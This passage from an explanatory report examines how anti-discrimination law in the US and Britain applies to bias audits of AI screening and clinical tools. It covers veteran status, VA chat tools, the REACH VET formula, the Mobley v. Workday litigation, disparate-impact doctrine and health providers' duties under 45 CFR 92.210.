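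An audit could also signal veteran status through the application form, but the form's disability question may affect the results. Kamruzzaman and Kim gave five models three applicants who differed only in their answer to a disability question, and every model most often chose the one who said they had no disability. Two of the models also preferred applicants who declined to answer over those who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini preferred those who disclosed one, so declining to answer is not a neutral baseline. The disability definition in the prompts mentioned PTSD, missing limbs and disfigurement from wounds, so an audit that asks about service but leaves the disability question blank might measure assumptions about disability.

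Yashwant and colleagues suggest two further controls. The first is to include unqualified applicants, which shows whether a detail wrongly promotes people as well as whether it wrongly demotes them. The second is to run a neutral version through the same checks as the demographic ones. In their illustration, even the neutral version produced a borderline finding. Without it, auditors might have attributed ordinary instability in the ranking to a demographic detail.

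The audit would also have to be fairly large. If 12% of pairs flip, an auditor needs about 1,040 different cases to reliably detect a net gap of 3 percentage points, according to the formula Young and Matthews use. Checking whether the gap shrinks when the note rules out exposure takes roughly twice as many cases, because it compares two gaps, each with its own noise.

### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

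Clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system already use general-purpose chat tools. VA's Office of Inspector General examined two of them, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). It found that VA staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal app. Of the 79 clinical prompts, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. The app doesn't record how often staff use each prompt, and VA has no way to measure how widely clinicians use the tools.

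VA had not classified either chat tool as high-impact, a federal category that triggers testing and monitoring. It did classify Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts for the chat tools had a similar function. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

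VA also can't identify which records its staff wrote with AI. The inspectors searched VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and a clinician might report only what happened to the patient. In its reply, VA agreed to evaluate safeguards for the chat tools and to add AI to its safety reporting, with a target date of April 2027.

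The review did not test whether the tools treat groups of patients differently. Comparing veterans with non-veterans would be of limited use at VA, because nearly all its patients are veterans. A more useful audit would compare women with men, or veterans who saw combat with those who didn't. It could start with the prompts for notes and summaries, because in Rickman's study of care records, one model's summaries left out more of women's health problems than men's.

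Some research examines language models and suicide risk among veterans, but it addresses other questions. Lauderdale and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini descriptions of four fictional veterans and compared their ratings with those of 42 mental health professionals. The models rated the most acute case as less acute than the professionals did, and the least acute case as more acute. ChatGPT-4o recommended hospitalization for all four.

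The four veterans differed in race, sex, age and branch of service as well as in their symptoms, so the study can't show which of these affected a rating. It also didn't include a civilian with the same symptoms. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* used a much larger group of real veterans and found that models that use context in clinical notes often predicted risk at least as well as methods that count words. It can't isolate the effect of veteran status either, because everyone in the group had served.

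### The dispute over REACH VET

VA has used REACH VET for suicide prevention since 2017. It is a statistical formula, an older kind of model than a language model. It uses 61 risk factors from patients' records to flag the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk, and a clinician who knows the patient then contacts them. Lauderdale and colleagues describe an evaluation in which patients made fewer suicide attempts and completed more appointments after the programme began. Deaths by suicide did not change, but the evaluation may have been too small to detect a difference.

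The Fuller Project, a US newsroom, reported in 2024 that the formula gave priority to white veterans and extra weight to men who were divorced or widowed, but not to any group of women. The formula did not count military sexual trauma or violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. Lauderdale and colleagues likewise cite concerns that its risk factors mostly predict suicide in white men.

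Men in general die by suicide more often than women, so using sex as a predictor is not necessarily a mistake. The missing risk factors are a more serious problem, because the formula flags only people with extreme scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have a 2% risk because of past trauma and the rest have a 0.1% risk. A formula that includes trauma can identify those 100, but one that omits it gives all 10,000 women the average risk of about 0.12%, and flags none of them if the cut-off is 1%.

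In 2025, VA introduced a revised version that drops race and ethnicity and adds military sexual trauma and partner violence. The new factors address the problem directly, but the effect of dropping race is harder to predict because including race sometimes improves predictions, as Zink and colleagues found for bowel cancer. VA could check by comparing how many patients who later attempted suicide each version would have flagged in each group.

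### Are veterans a protected group?

Makovska and colleagues write that veterans fall outside the lists of legally protected characteristics from which benchmarks often take their categories. This is true of the list they mention, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws covering race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability and genetic information. However, Congress and many states protect veterans through other statutes, so benchmark designers who copied the commission's list left out a group that has had legal protection at work for decades.

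The main federal statute, the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994 (USERRA), forbids employers of any size to deny someone a job, promotion or benefit because of past, present or future military service. It therefore covers both veterans and reservists whom employers reject for fear they will be called up.

USERRA uses a motivating-factor test. The worker must show that service was one of the reasons for the decision, but not that it was the only one. The employer then loses unless it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway.

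A counterfactual pair is directly relevant to both steps. Suppose an employer interviews applicants who score at least 7, and a model gives a reservist a 6. If the score rises to 8 when the auditor replaces the reserve service with equivalent civilian work, the change is evidence that service affected the decision. If the score stays at 6, the employer has evidence for its defence. The auditor would need to run each version several times to rule out noise.

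It is less clear whether a model's use of military service counts as the employer's motive. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable under USERRA when a supervisor's hostility to military service leads someone else to dismiss a worker. A recruiter who relies on a model's score resembles the person who made the final decision in that case. But the ruling depended on what the supervisor intended, and a court might not find a comparable intention behind a score. Because USERRA focuses on motive, it is also a poor tool against neutral practices that disadvantage veterans by accident, such as searching for civilian job titles.

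The Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1974 (VEVRAA) bars employers with federal contracts above a set value from discriminating against protected veterans, and requires these employers to take active steps to recruit and promote them. The Act protects four groups: disabled veterans, people who left the forces within the past three years, those who served on active duty in a war or recognised campaign, and those with a particular service medal. Someone who served entirely in peacetime and left ten years ago may not be in any of these groups.

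Many US application forms ask about protected veteran status because of the Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act. Its regulations have required federal contractors to invite applicants to answer and to keep the answers confidential. A contractor would therefore struggle to justify passing the answers to a screening model, but could use them separately to audit the model's results.

State laws often go further than federal law. California forbids employment discrimination based on veteran or military status. Illinois protects military status, which includes veterans, and separately protects people with some kinds of unfavourable discharge. Washington protects honourably discharged veterans in employment, credit, insurance and public accommodations. Colorado's 2024 AI law included veteran status in its definition of algorithmic discrimination, but the state has since repealed that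 definition.

Federal law has no general ban on discrimination against patients or borrowers because they are veterans. The main ban on discrimination in federally funded health care covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not veteran status, and the main credit discrimination law also omits it. If a hospital's model gave veterans less urgent triage levels, a patient might have a claim under state law, or under disability law if the disparity resulted from an injury or PTSD. Whether a disparity based only on the patient's service is lawful could depend on the state.

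### When employers must favour veterans

Some employers must favor veterans over other applicants. When a US federal agency scores applicants numerically, it adds 5 points to an eligible veteran's passing score, and usually 10 if the veteran has a service-connected disability. Many states have similar rules for public jobs. A model that tends to score veterans higher doesn't satisfy these rules, because the law sets who qualifies and how large the advantage is. A public employer would do better to have the model score applicants without information about their military service, then add the points separately.

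A preference for veterans usually favors men. The Supreme Court considered one such preference in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because federal law had long limited the number of women in the military.

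The court upheld the preference by seven votes to two. It held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids a legislature from adopting a law "because of" its harm to women, but not merely "in spite of" that harm. Massachusetts had wanted to help veterans, and the preference also disadvantaged non-veteran men. The two dissenting judges thought the effect on women was so severe and predictable that the state must have intended it.

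The effect can be just as large when an employer tells a model to put veterans first. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, the employer can interview ten of them, and eight of the men and one of the women are veterans. If the men and women are equally qualified, a model that ignores service would choose about five of each on average. With an absolute preference, the nine veterans get nine of the ten interviews, so at least eight of the people interviewed are men.

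A public employer can usually defend a gap between men and women caused by a veterans' preference, because the main US employment discrimination law expressly preserves veterans' preferences created by other laws. A private employer that creates its own preference has a weaker defence, unless it is in one of the many states whose statutes allow such preferences. An auditor who finds such a gap in a shortlist therefore needs to know whether the employer applied a veterans' preference, and under which law.

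### The British duty to consider service

Britain's Equality Act 2010 does not list veteran status as a protected characteristic, although an injured veteran may be protected as a disabled person. Veterans are covered by the Armed Forces Covenant, a public promise that military service should not disadvantage those who serve or have served, or their families. Since November 2022, councils, NHS bodies and some other public bodies have had a legal duty to have "due regard" to the covenant's principles in certain housing, health and education functions. In 2025 the government announced plans to extend the duty to central government and to more areas of policy.

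"Due regard" means a public body must properly consider how service has affected people. The body doesn't have to reach a particular result, and a veteran can't use the duty to bring an ordinary discrimination claim. Under the principles, special provision for veterans can be justified. NHS policy, for example, gives veterans priority for conditions that result from their service, but patients with a more urgent clinical need still come first.

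A model could therefore pass a paired test while the council that uses it fails in its duty. Suppose a model ranks housing applicants partly by how long they have lived in the area, and gives the same score to a soldier's widow and a civilian who have each lived there for one year. The paired test finds no disparity. But the widow may have lived there for only a year because of her husband's postings, and the duty requires the council to consider whether that puts her at a disadvantage.

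## When does a measured disparity amount to discrimination under US law?

A changed answer within a counterfactual pair suggests disparate treatment, and a gap in outcomes between groups of real applicants suggests disparate impact. Neither result is enough to prove a claim, because a claimant must also prove things that an audit doesn't measure. Patients also have fewer ways to sue than job applicants.

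### What a claimant must prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US employment discrimination law, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate laws cover age and disability. The table draws on the elements of each claim set out in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software.

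| Claim | The claimant must show that | An audit can supply | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | she belongs to a protected group and had the qualifications | nothing, if its applicants are invented | her own record |
| Disparate treatment | the employer took an adverse action against her | a lower score under one label | proof that the score cost her the job |
| Disparate treatment | similar people outside her group did better | a nearly perfect comparison | a real decision about a real person |
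| Disparate treatment | the employer intended to discriminate | proof that the output depends on the cue | what the employer wanted and knew |
| Disparate impact | her group fared significantly worse | selection rates, if the applicants are real | nothing, if the data are complete |
| Disparate impact | a specific practice caused the gap | reruns with one feature changed | the employer's settings, and what recruiters did with the scores |

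Most published audits test a general model through its developer's interface, while an employer's product adds instructions, filters and cut-offs. Even two copies of the same model can behave differently, as Young and Matthews found with Gemma's opioid recommendations. The most useful test for a claimant would be to submit her own application to the employer's actual system several times under her name and several times under another.

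A plaintiff may struggle to get a company's bias test results. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results of Workday's own tests, Law360 reported in June 2026.

A paired test fits the legal idea of causation well. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the ordinary test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Title VII has a lower standard, under which race need only be one motivating factor, although an employer that would have made the same decision anyway avoids paying damages. Age claims must meet the ordinary test.

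An audit measures an average, but a claimant must usually show what happened in her own case. Suppose a label lowers every applicant's chance of an interview from 50% to 47%. Out of 100 applicants with the label, 53 get no interview. If the label never helps anyone, 50 of them would have missed out without it, so it made the difference for three. The chance that any one of the 53 is among those three is about 6%. An audit could detect this effect with great confidence without enabling any applicant to prove that she was one of the three.

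The legal standard is the same whichever group a disparity favours. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a disparate treatment claim. Several of the hiring audits found models that favoured Black applicants or women, and a white man denied an interview because of such a preference would have to prove the same elements as any other plaintiff.

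### Can a model's reliance on race count as intent?

Courts have barely tested this question. The best argument for finding intent is that a rule can discriminate without hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men towards their pensions because women live longer on average. This was true, and the employer had nothing against women, but the Supreme Court held that the rule violated Title VII because it treated each woman according to her sex. A model that scores an applicant lower when her résumé says "Black" applies a similar rule, and an employer that uses the score applies that rule to her.

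The best reply is that somebody at the pension plan chose to use sex, whereas an employer that buys a model may not know that race affects the scores. A statistical association in a model doesn't obviously reflect anyone's purpose. Courts also distinguish between wanting a harmful result and knowing about it, as the Supreme Court did in *Feeney*, the veterans' preference case. In *Mobley*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for this reason, holding that Workday's alleged awareness of its tools' effects wasn't enough. Mobley can ask to bring the claims back if he finds evidence of intent.

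However, that rule about awareness comes from cases about neutral policies. A tool whose scores fall when only the applicant's race changes isn't neutral. An employer that keeps using it after an audit shows this is in a much weaker position, because it is knowingly treating people differently by race, which is closer to *Manhart* than to *Feeney*. An employer that sends résumés to a model it bought, without any sign of a problem, has a much better defence.

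This distinction gives employers a reason not to test, and it could also leave nobody responsible. Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject all graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't covered either, no one would be liable.

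Proxies make intent harder to prove. A model may penalise applicants for their college or neighbourhood without any reference to race. If the employer chose that criterion to exclude Black applicants, the claim is disparate treatment. Otherwise the criterion is a neutral practice, and the applicant has to rely on disparate impact.

### Selecting 300 and 225

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the same job. A tool selects 300 (30%) from group A and 225 (22.5%) from group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75.

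That ratio is below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb that courts don't have to follow. The commission that enforces Title VII plans to rescind part of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

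Courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 225 of 1,000 from another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.75, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 7,000 times. Selecting 12 of 40 and 9 of 40 gives the same ratio, but chance could easily produce that gap. Selecting 300 of 1,000 and 250 of 1,000 gives a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 times.

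A tool can select two groups at different rates even if an auditor changes only the group label on each application and finds no difference. For example, the tool might select 40% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 15% of those with a gap, whichever group they belong to. If gaps are more common in one group, the tool will select a smaller share of that group.

| | Unbroken history | Selected (40%) | Gap in history | Selected (15%) | Total selected |
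|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 240 | 400 | 60 | 300 |
| Group B | 300 | 120 | 700 | 105 | 225 |

The group label has no effect on the tool's output, but people in group B are less likely to have an unbroken employment history. The paired test is good evidence against a disparate treatment claim based on the tool's use of the label, but it does not rebut a disparate impact claim based on how the tool treats gaps in employment.

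A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the US government, sets out these steps and then argues for a narrower reading of each. The opinion is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact.

The applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. An auditor could rerun the same 2,000 applications through a version of the tool that ignores employment gaps. If that version selects 265 from group A and 260 from group B, the treatment of employment gaps explains nearly all of the disparity. With a less transparent model, it may be impossible to isolate the effect of one feature. Title VII then allows the applicant to challenge the whole process as a single practice if she can show that its parts can't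 be separated for analysis.

The employer can't necessarily answer this evidence by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a test eliminated a disproportionate number of Black candidates, but the employer then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the candidates who failed the test could still challenge it. Similarly, a recruiter who adds people from group B after the tool has made its selection doesn't help those the tool excluded.

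Next, the employer must show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records showing that people with recent gaps made more mistakes in that job. A vendor's claim that its tool finds good workers in general would be weaker evidence, because the claim isn't specific to the position.

The Office of Legal Counsel would accept a much weaker justification. In its view, a practice only has to be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and ordinary requirements are presumed to be job-related. Under that standard, the employer could probably win by arguing that people's skills decline when they aren't working.

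This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Yet the office lists high-school graduation as a presumptively job-related requirement. It also takes its standard of reasonableness partly from a housing case, although Congress stated in 1991 that it was writing *Griggs*'s concept of business necessity into Title VII. The opinion doesn't have the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), so applicants can still sue and ask a court to reject it.

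If the employer proves its defence, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. The version that selects 265 and 260 is an obvious candidate. Alternatives are easy to find with software, because an auditor can change one setting and rerun every application in an afternoon.

It is much harder to show that the alternative works equally well. The employer knows how the people it hired performed, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable, the applicant should lose. Effectiveness is nearly always debatable for people the employer never hired, so few applicants could meet this standard.

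The office accepts that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination. If courts adopted its view, paired tests would become more important, and the disparity in this example, which a paired test can't detect, would be very hard to challenge.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he hadn't shown that the discrimination laws covered a software company, but allowed him to revise it.

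In July 2024, Judge Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims continue. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent when employers delegate the job of rejecting or advancing applicants to its software. Her reasoning applied whether a person or a program did that job. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that software had rejected him.

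Lin contrasted Workday with a company that makes spreadsheets. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the employer alone decides whom to hire, so the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent. She also rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't shown that it finds candidates for employers.

Her reasoning would probably cover a vendor that sells résumé screening built on a language model. The case is harder when a recruiter pastes résumés into a general chatbot. Unlike a spreadsheet, the chatbot evaluates the applicants, but its developer may never have agreed to screen them for the employer.

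The case then grew. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her reasoning that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged them, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Four more rulings or reported decisions followed in 2026:

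- In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.
- At the start of June came the report that Workday could keep its bias tests private.
- Later in June, she let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that a vendor can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. She also kept a disability claim that the tools use proxies such as medical leave.
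- In July, in the latest ruling, she refused to let Workday take the question about age claims to the appeals court before the case ends.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and not to let the case proceed on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Workday also argues that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject.

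The point about configuration is serious, because a feature that an employer never switched on can't have caused that employer's rejections. Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would need selection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without each feature.

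According to Workday, no one has made that comparison. It argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from the case don't include it, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday has also stated that it doesn't train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That would help against a claim of disparate treatment, but it isn't a defence to disparate impact. The tools could still rely on proxies. Mobley's résumé listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and a 1995 graduation date, and Lin found it plausible that software could infer his race and age from them.

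### Why patients have weaker claims

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, so it doesn't protect patients. Title VI of the same Act bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin by organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals. In health care, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 also bans discrimination based on sex, age or disability.

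The main obstacle for patients is *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Martha Sandoval sued Alabama because it offered its driving licence exam only in English, which disadvantaged people born abroad. Federal regulations under Title VI banned practices with such effects. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. Private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.

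Suppose a triage model gives less urgent levels to patients with public insurance, and Black patients are more likely than white patients to have it. A Black patient can't bring a disparate impact claim under Title VI, although a job applicant with similar evidence could bring one and make the employer justify the practice. A federal agency with a disparate impact rule could still enforce it, but the Justice Department withdrew its own rule in December 2025.

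Section 1557 might offer another way to bring a claim, but it uses the enforcement mechanisms of Title VI and other older laws. Courts have disagreed about what that means, and many have refused to allow private disparate impact claims about race. Disability law leaves more room to challenge neutral practices that deny people meaningful access to care.

Most patients therefore need evidence of intent, which makes a paired test more relevant than a gap between groups. In the triage audit by Young and Matthews, DeepSeek more often rated a woman with chest pain as less urgent than an otherwise identical man. If a hospital knew its own system did this and kept using it, a woman whose heart attack went untreated could argue that the hospital had treated her worse because of her sex.

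The hospital could reply that sex is relevant to the diagnosis. Employers can rarely make this kind of argument, because Title VII lets them treat sex, religion or national origin as a genuine requirement for only a few jobs, and never lets them treat race as one. A patient who was physically harmed might do better to sue for malpractice, since she would have to prove careless treatment but not discrimination.

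### Can worse wording or quality be unlawful?

A worker can sue over a fairly small harm, but it has to affect her job. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police department moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow out of its intelligence division, allegedly because her new commander wanted a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost a take-home car, a regular weekday schedule and more prestigious work. The Supreme Court held that she had to show some harm to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but that the harm didn't have to be significant.

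After *Muldrow*, an employer can't treat a disparity as lawful just because it's small. If an employer paid a woman 1% less because a model estimated a lower salary for her, as models did in the audit by Keita and colleagues, the lower pay would clearly be a harm. She would still have to prove the other elements of her claim, including intent, because *Muldrow* changed only how much harm a worker must show.

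If a model writes a colder performance review for a woman but her pay, duties and prospects stay the same, she would struggle to identify a term or condition of her employment that got worse. If her manager used the review to deny her a training course, she could point to that denial. Hostile wording can also amount to harassment, but only if it is severe or frequent enough to change her working conditions.

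The same reasoning applies to applicants. Two rejection letters that differ only in warmth leave both people without the job. But a summary that omits a woman's main qualification could keep her from getting an interview. Her claim would then be about the lost interview, and the summary would be evidence of why she lost it.

The Supreme Court further limited what patients can recover in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022). A deaf and legally blind woman had sued a physiotherapy provider that refused to supply a sign language interpreter. The Court held that she couldn't recover damages for emotional distress under the disability law she relied on or under the Affordable Care Act. A patient who gets the right advice from a hospital's chatbot in a condescending reply would therefore usually have no damages to claim under those laws. If the chatbot failed to advise an urgent electrocardiogram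 and the patient suffered heart damage as a result, she could claim for the injury, provided she could also prove intentional discrimination.

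## What must US organisations test or disclose?

Few US laws require an organisation to test a model for disparities. As of December 2026, New York City requires a yearly audit of some hiring tools, federally funded health providers must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination risks, and federal agencies must test the AI they use for important decisions. States more often require organisations to tell people about a model than to test it. No general federal law requires a private employer to test a screening model or tell applicants about it.

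### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and told the Attorney General to start repealing the rules they are based on. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* adds that the directive also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift court orders already won in such cases.

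In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close charges based solely on disparate impact. Workers must file a charge with the commission before they can sue under Title VII. If the commission closes the charge, they can still sue within 90 days, but without the commission's investigation. This is a serious loss in cases about hiring models, because the commission can demand an employer's selection records, while a rejected applicant can't get them until a lawsuit is well under way.

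Other agencies changed their rules under Title VI, the ban on race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department's rule took effect on 10 December 2025, and the health department's in July 2026. The Education Department made the same change in July, and HR Dive reports that the Labor Department has too. The most important clause they removed had barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. Under that clause, the health department could have investigated a hospital whose triage model disadvantaged Black patients by rating people with public insurance as less urgent. Patients already could not sue over such effects, so LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, concludes that they are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

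Title VII still contains the disparate impact provision Congress added in 1991, and neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute. Job applicants can therefore still bring the kind of claim Derek Mobley brought against Workday. LeadingAge notes that the Fair Housing Act also still recognises disparate impact.

The administration gives its legal and practical reasons in *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Justice Department argues that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *Sandoval*, so a rule against unintended effects goes further than the law Congress passed. It also argues that fear of liability pushes organisations to balance their results by race, which can be illegal, and that the old rules were costly and confusing.

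The argument from the statute is strong, although the court in *Sandoval* assumed without deciding that the old rules were valid. The argument about racial balancing is weaker for software. In the earlier hiring example, ignoring employment gaps removed nearly all the disparity without considering anyone's race.

Critics object that intent is much harder to prove than effect. The National Health Law Program argues in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that the old rules let communities challenge harmful delays in treatment without proving intent. In the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions* (2026), Congressman Bobby Scott warns that "colorblind" policies such as the use of AI could worsen disparities in Black maternal health.

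The Justice Department replies that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination, and HHS, the health department, has promised to consider them alongside other evidence. This evidence helps if a hospital is hiding a discriminatory motive, but not much if the hospital bought a model in good faith and nobody intended the disparity, which is probably more common.

However, enforcement was already rare. The Justice Department counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of recipients of its funding over five years, and it made about 21,600 awards over four years. It describes its past enforcement of the disparate-impact rules as "minimal and sporadic". The old rules may have done more by deterring organisations than through cases, but nobody has good figures on this deterrent effect.

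### The duty on health providers

The most direct federal duty on hospitals is 45 CFR 92.210, a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It has three parts:

- Providers must not discriminate through their use of "patient care decision support tools".
- They have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors" measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
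- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. All three apply to organisations that receive money from the health department, which includes most hospitals, and to the department's own programmes. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines a tool as anything, automated or not, that supports clinical decision-making. The definition includes paper flowcharts, and it clearly includes a language model that suggests a triage level.

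Whether an input measures race is harder to determine for a language model than for a statistical formula. A formula either has a field for race or doesn't, but a language model reads whatever is in the note. If the note begins "58-year-old Black woman", a hospital could hardly deny that the model receives her age, race and sex. If the note gives only a zip code and an insurance type, the duty to identify the tool may not apply to race, although the general ban still does.

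The health department's civil rights office explained providers' duties in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). Providers can choose their own methods, such as reading published studies or asking vendors which inputs a tool uses. The office suggests checking whether new software's output varies with a patient's race, sex, age or disability, which is essentially a paired test. It also suggests reducing the risk of discrimination by letting staff override the tool, auditing it in real use and telling patients about it.

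The office expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice, and it considers what information was available at the time. A hospital that used DeepSeek V3.1 for triage today would struggle to claim ignorance, because Young and Matthews have published evidence that the model rates women with chest pain as less urgent than otherwise identical men.

One of the letter's examples, the pulse oximeter, suggests a broad reading of the duty, because the device can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin even though nobody enters the patient's race. But the letter is guidance, not law, and the office sent it ten days before the change of administration in January 2025, so the current leadership could read the duty more narrowly.

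### Does the health rule still stand?

Section 92.210 still applies. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulations in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The health department's notice in the Federal Register does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the other provisions "remain in force".

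The July 2026 rule changed the department's Title VI regulations but not the wording of 92.210. It may still have weakened the protection against race discrimination, because the Section 1557 regulations require providers to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, and the department has deleted the one about discriminatory effects. A patient advocate could argue that the Section 1557 regulations also contain a general ban and expressly state that the specific prohibitions do not limit it. Courts have not settled the question, but the department is unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended racial gap. The July rule did not affect the rules on age and disability, which come from other statutes.

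If a hospital knowingly keeps using a model that responds to race directly, the department can still investigate that as possible intentional discrimination.

The list of traits omits homelessness, income and veteran status, which had large effects in the medical audits. The regulation's definition of sex discrimination still covers sexual orientation, but its inclusion of gender identity no longer has legal force. A hospital therefore has a clearer duty under this regulation if its model over-refers gay patients for mental health assessments than if it over-refers transgender patients.

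The regulation probably covers psychiatric history in many cases. Its definition of disability includes a record of an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and a past psychiatric illness can meet that definition. Frequent emergency department visits, which similarly lowered a patient's priority in the UT Southwestern study, are not a protected trait.

Under the same regulations, if a hospital uses a model to translate text that is critical to a patient's rights or care, such as discharge instructions, a qualified human translator must review the translation. This rule is stricter than anything in 92.210, which doesn't require a human to check a triage level.

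Section 92.210 sets no maximum disparity and doesn't require a hospital to publish its tests. A patient may therefore never learn whether her hospital tested its triage model or what the results were.

### What federal agencies must do

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Uses presumed to be high-impact include medical diagnosis, risk assessment and federal hiring.

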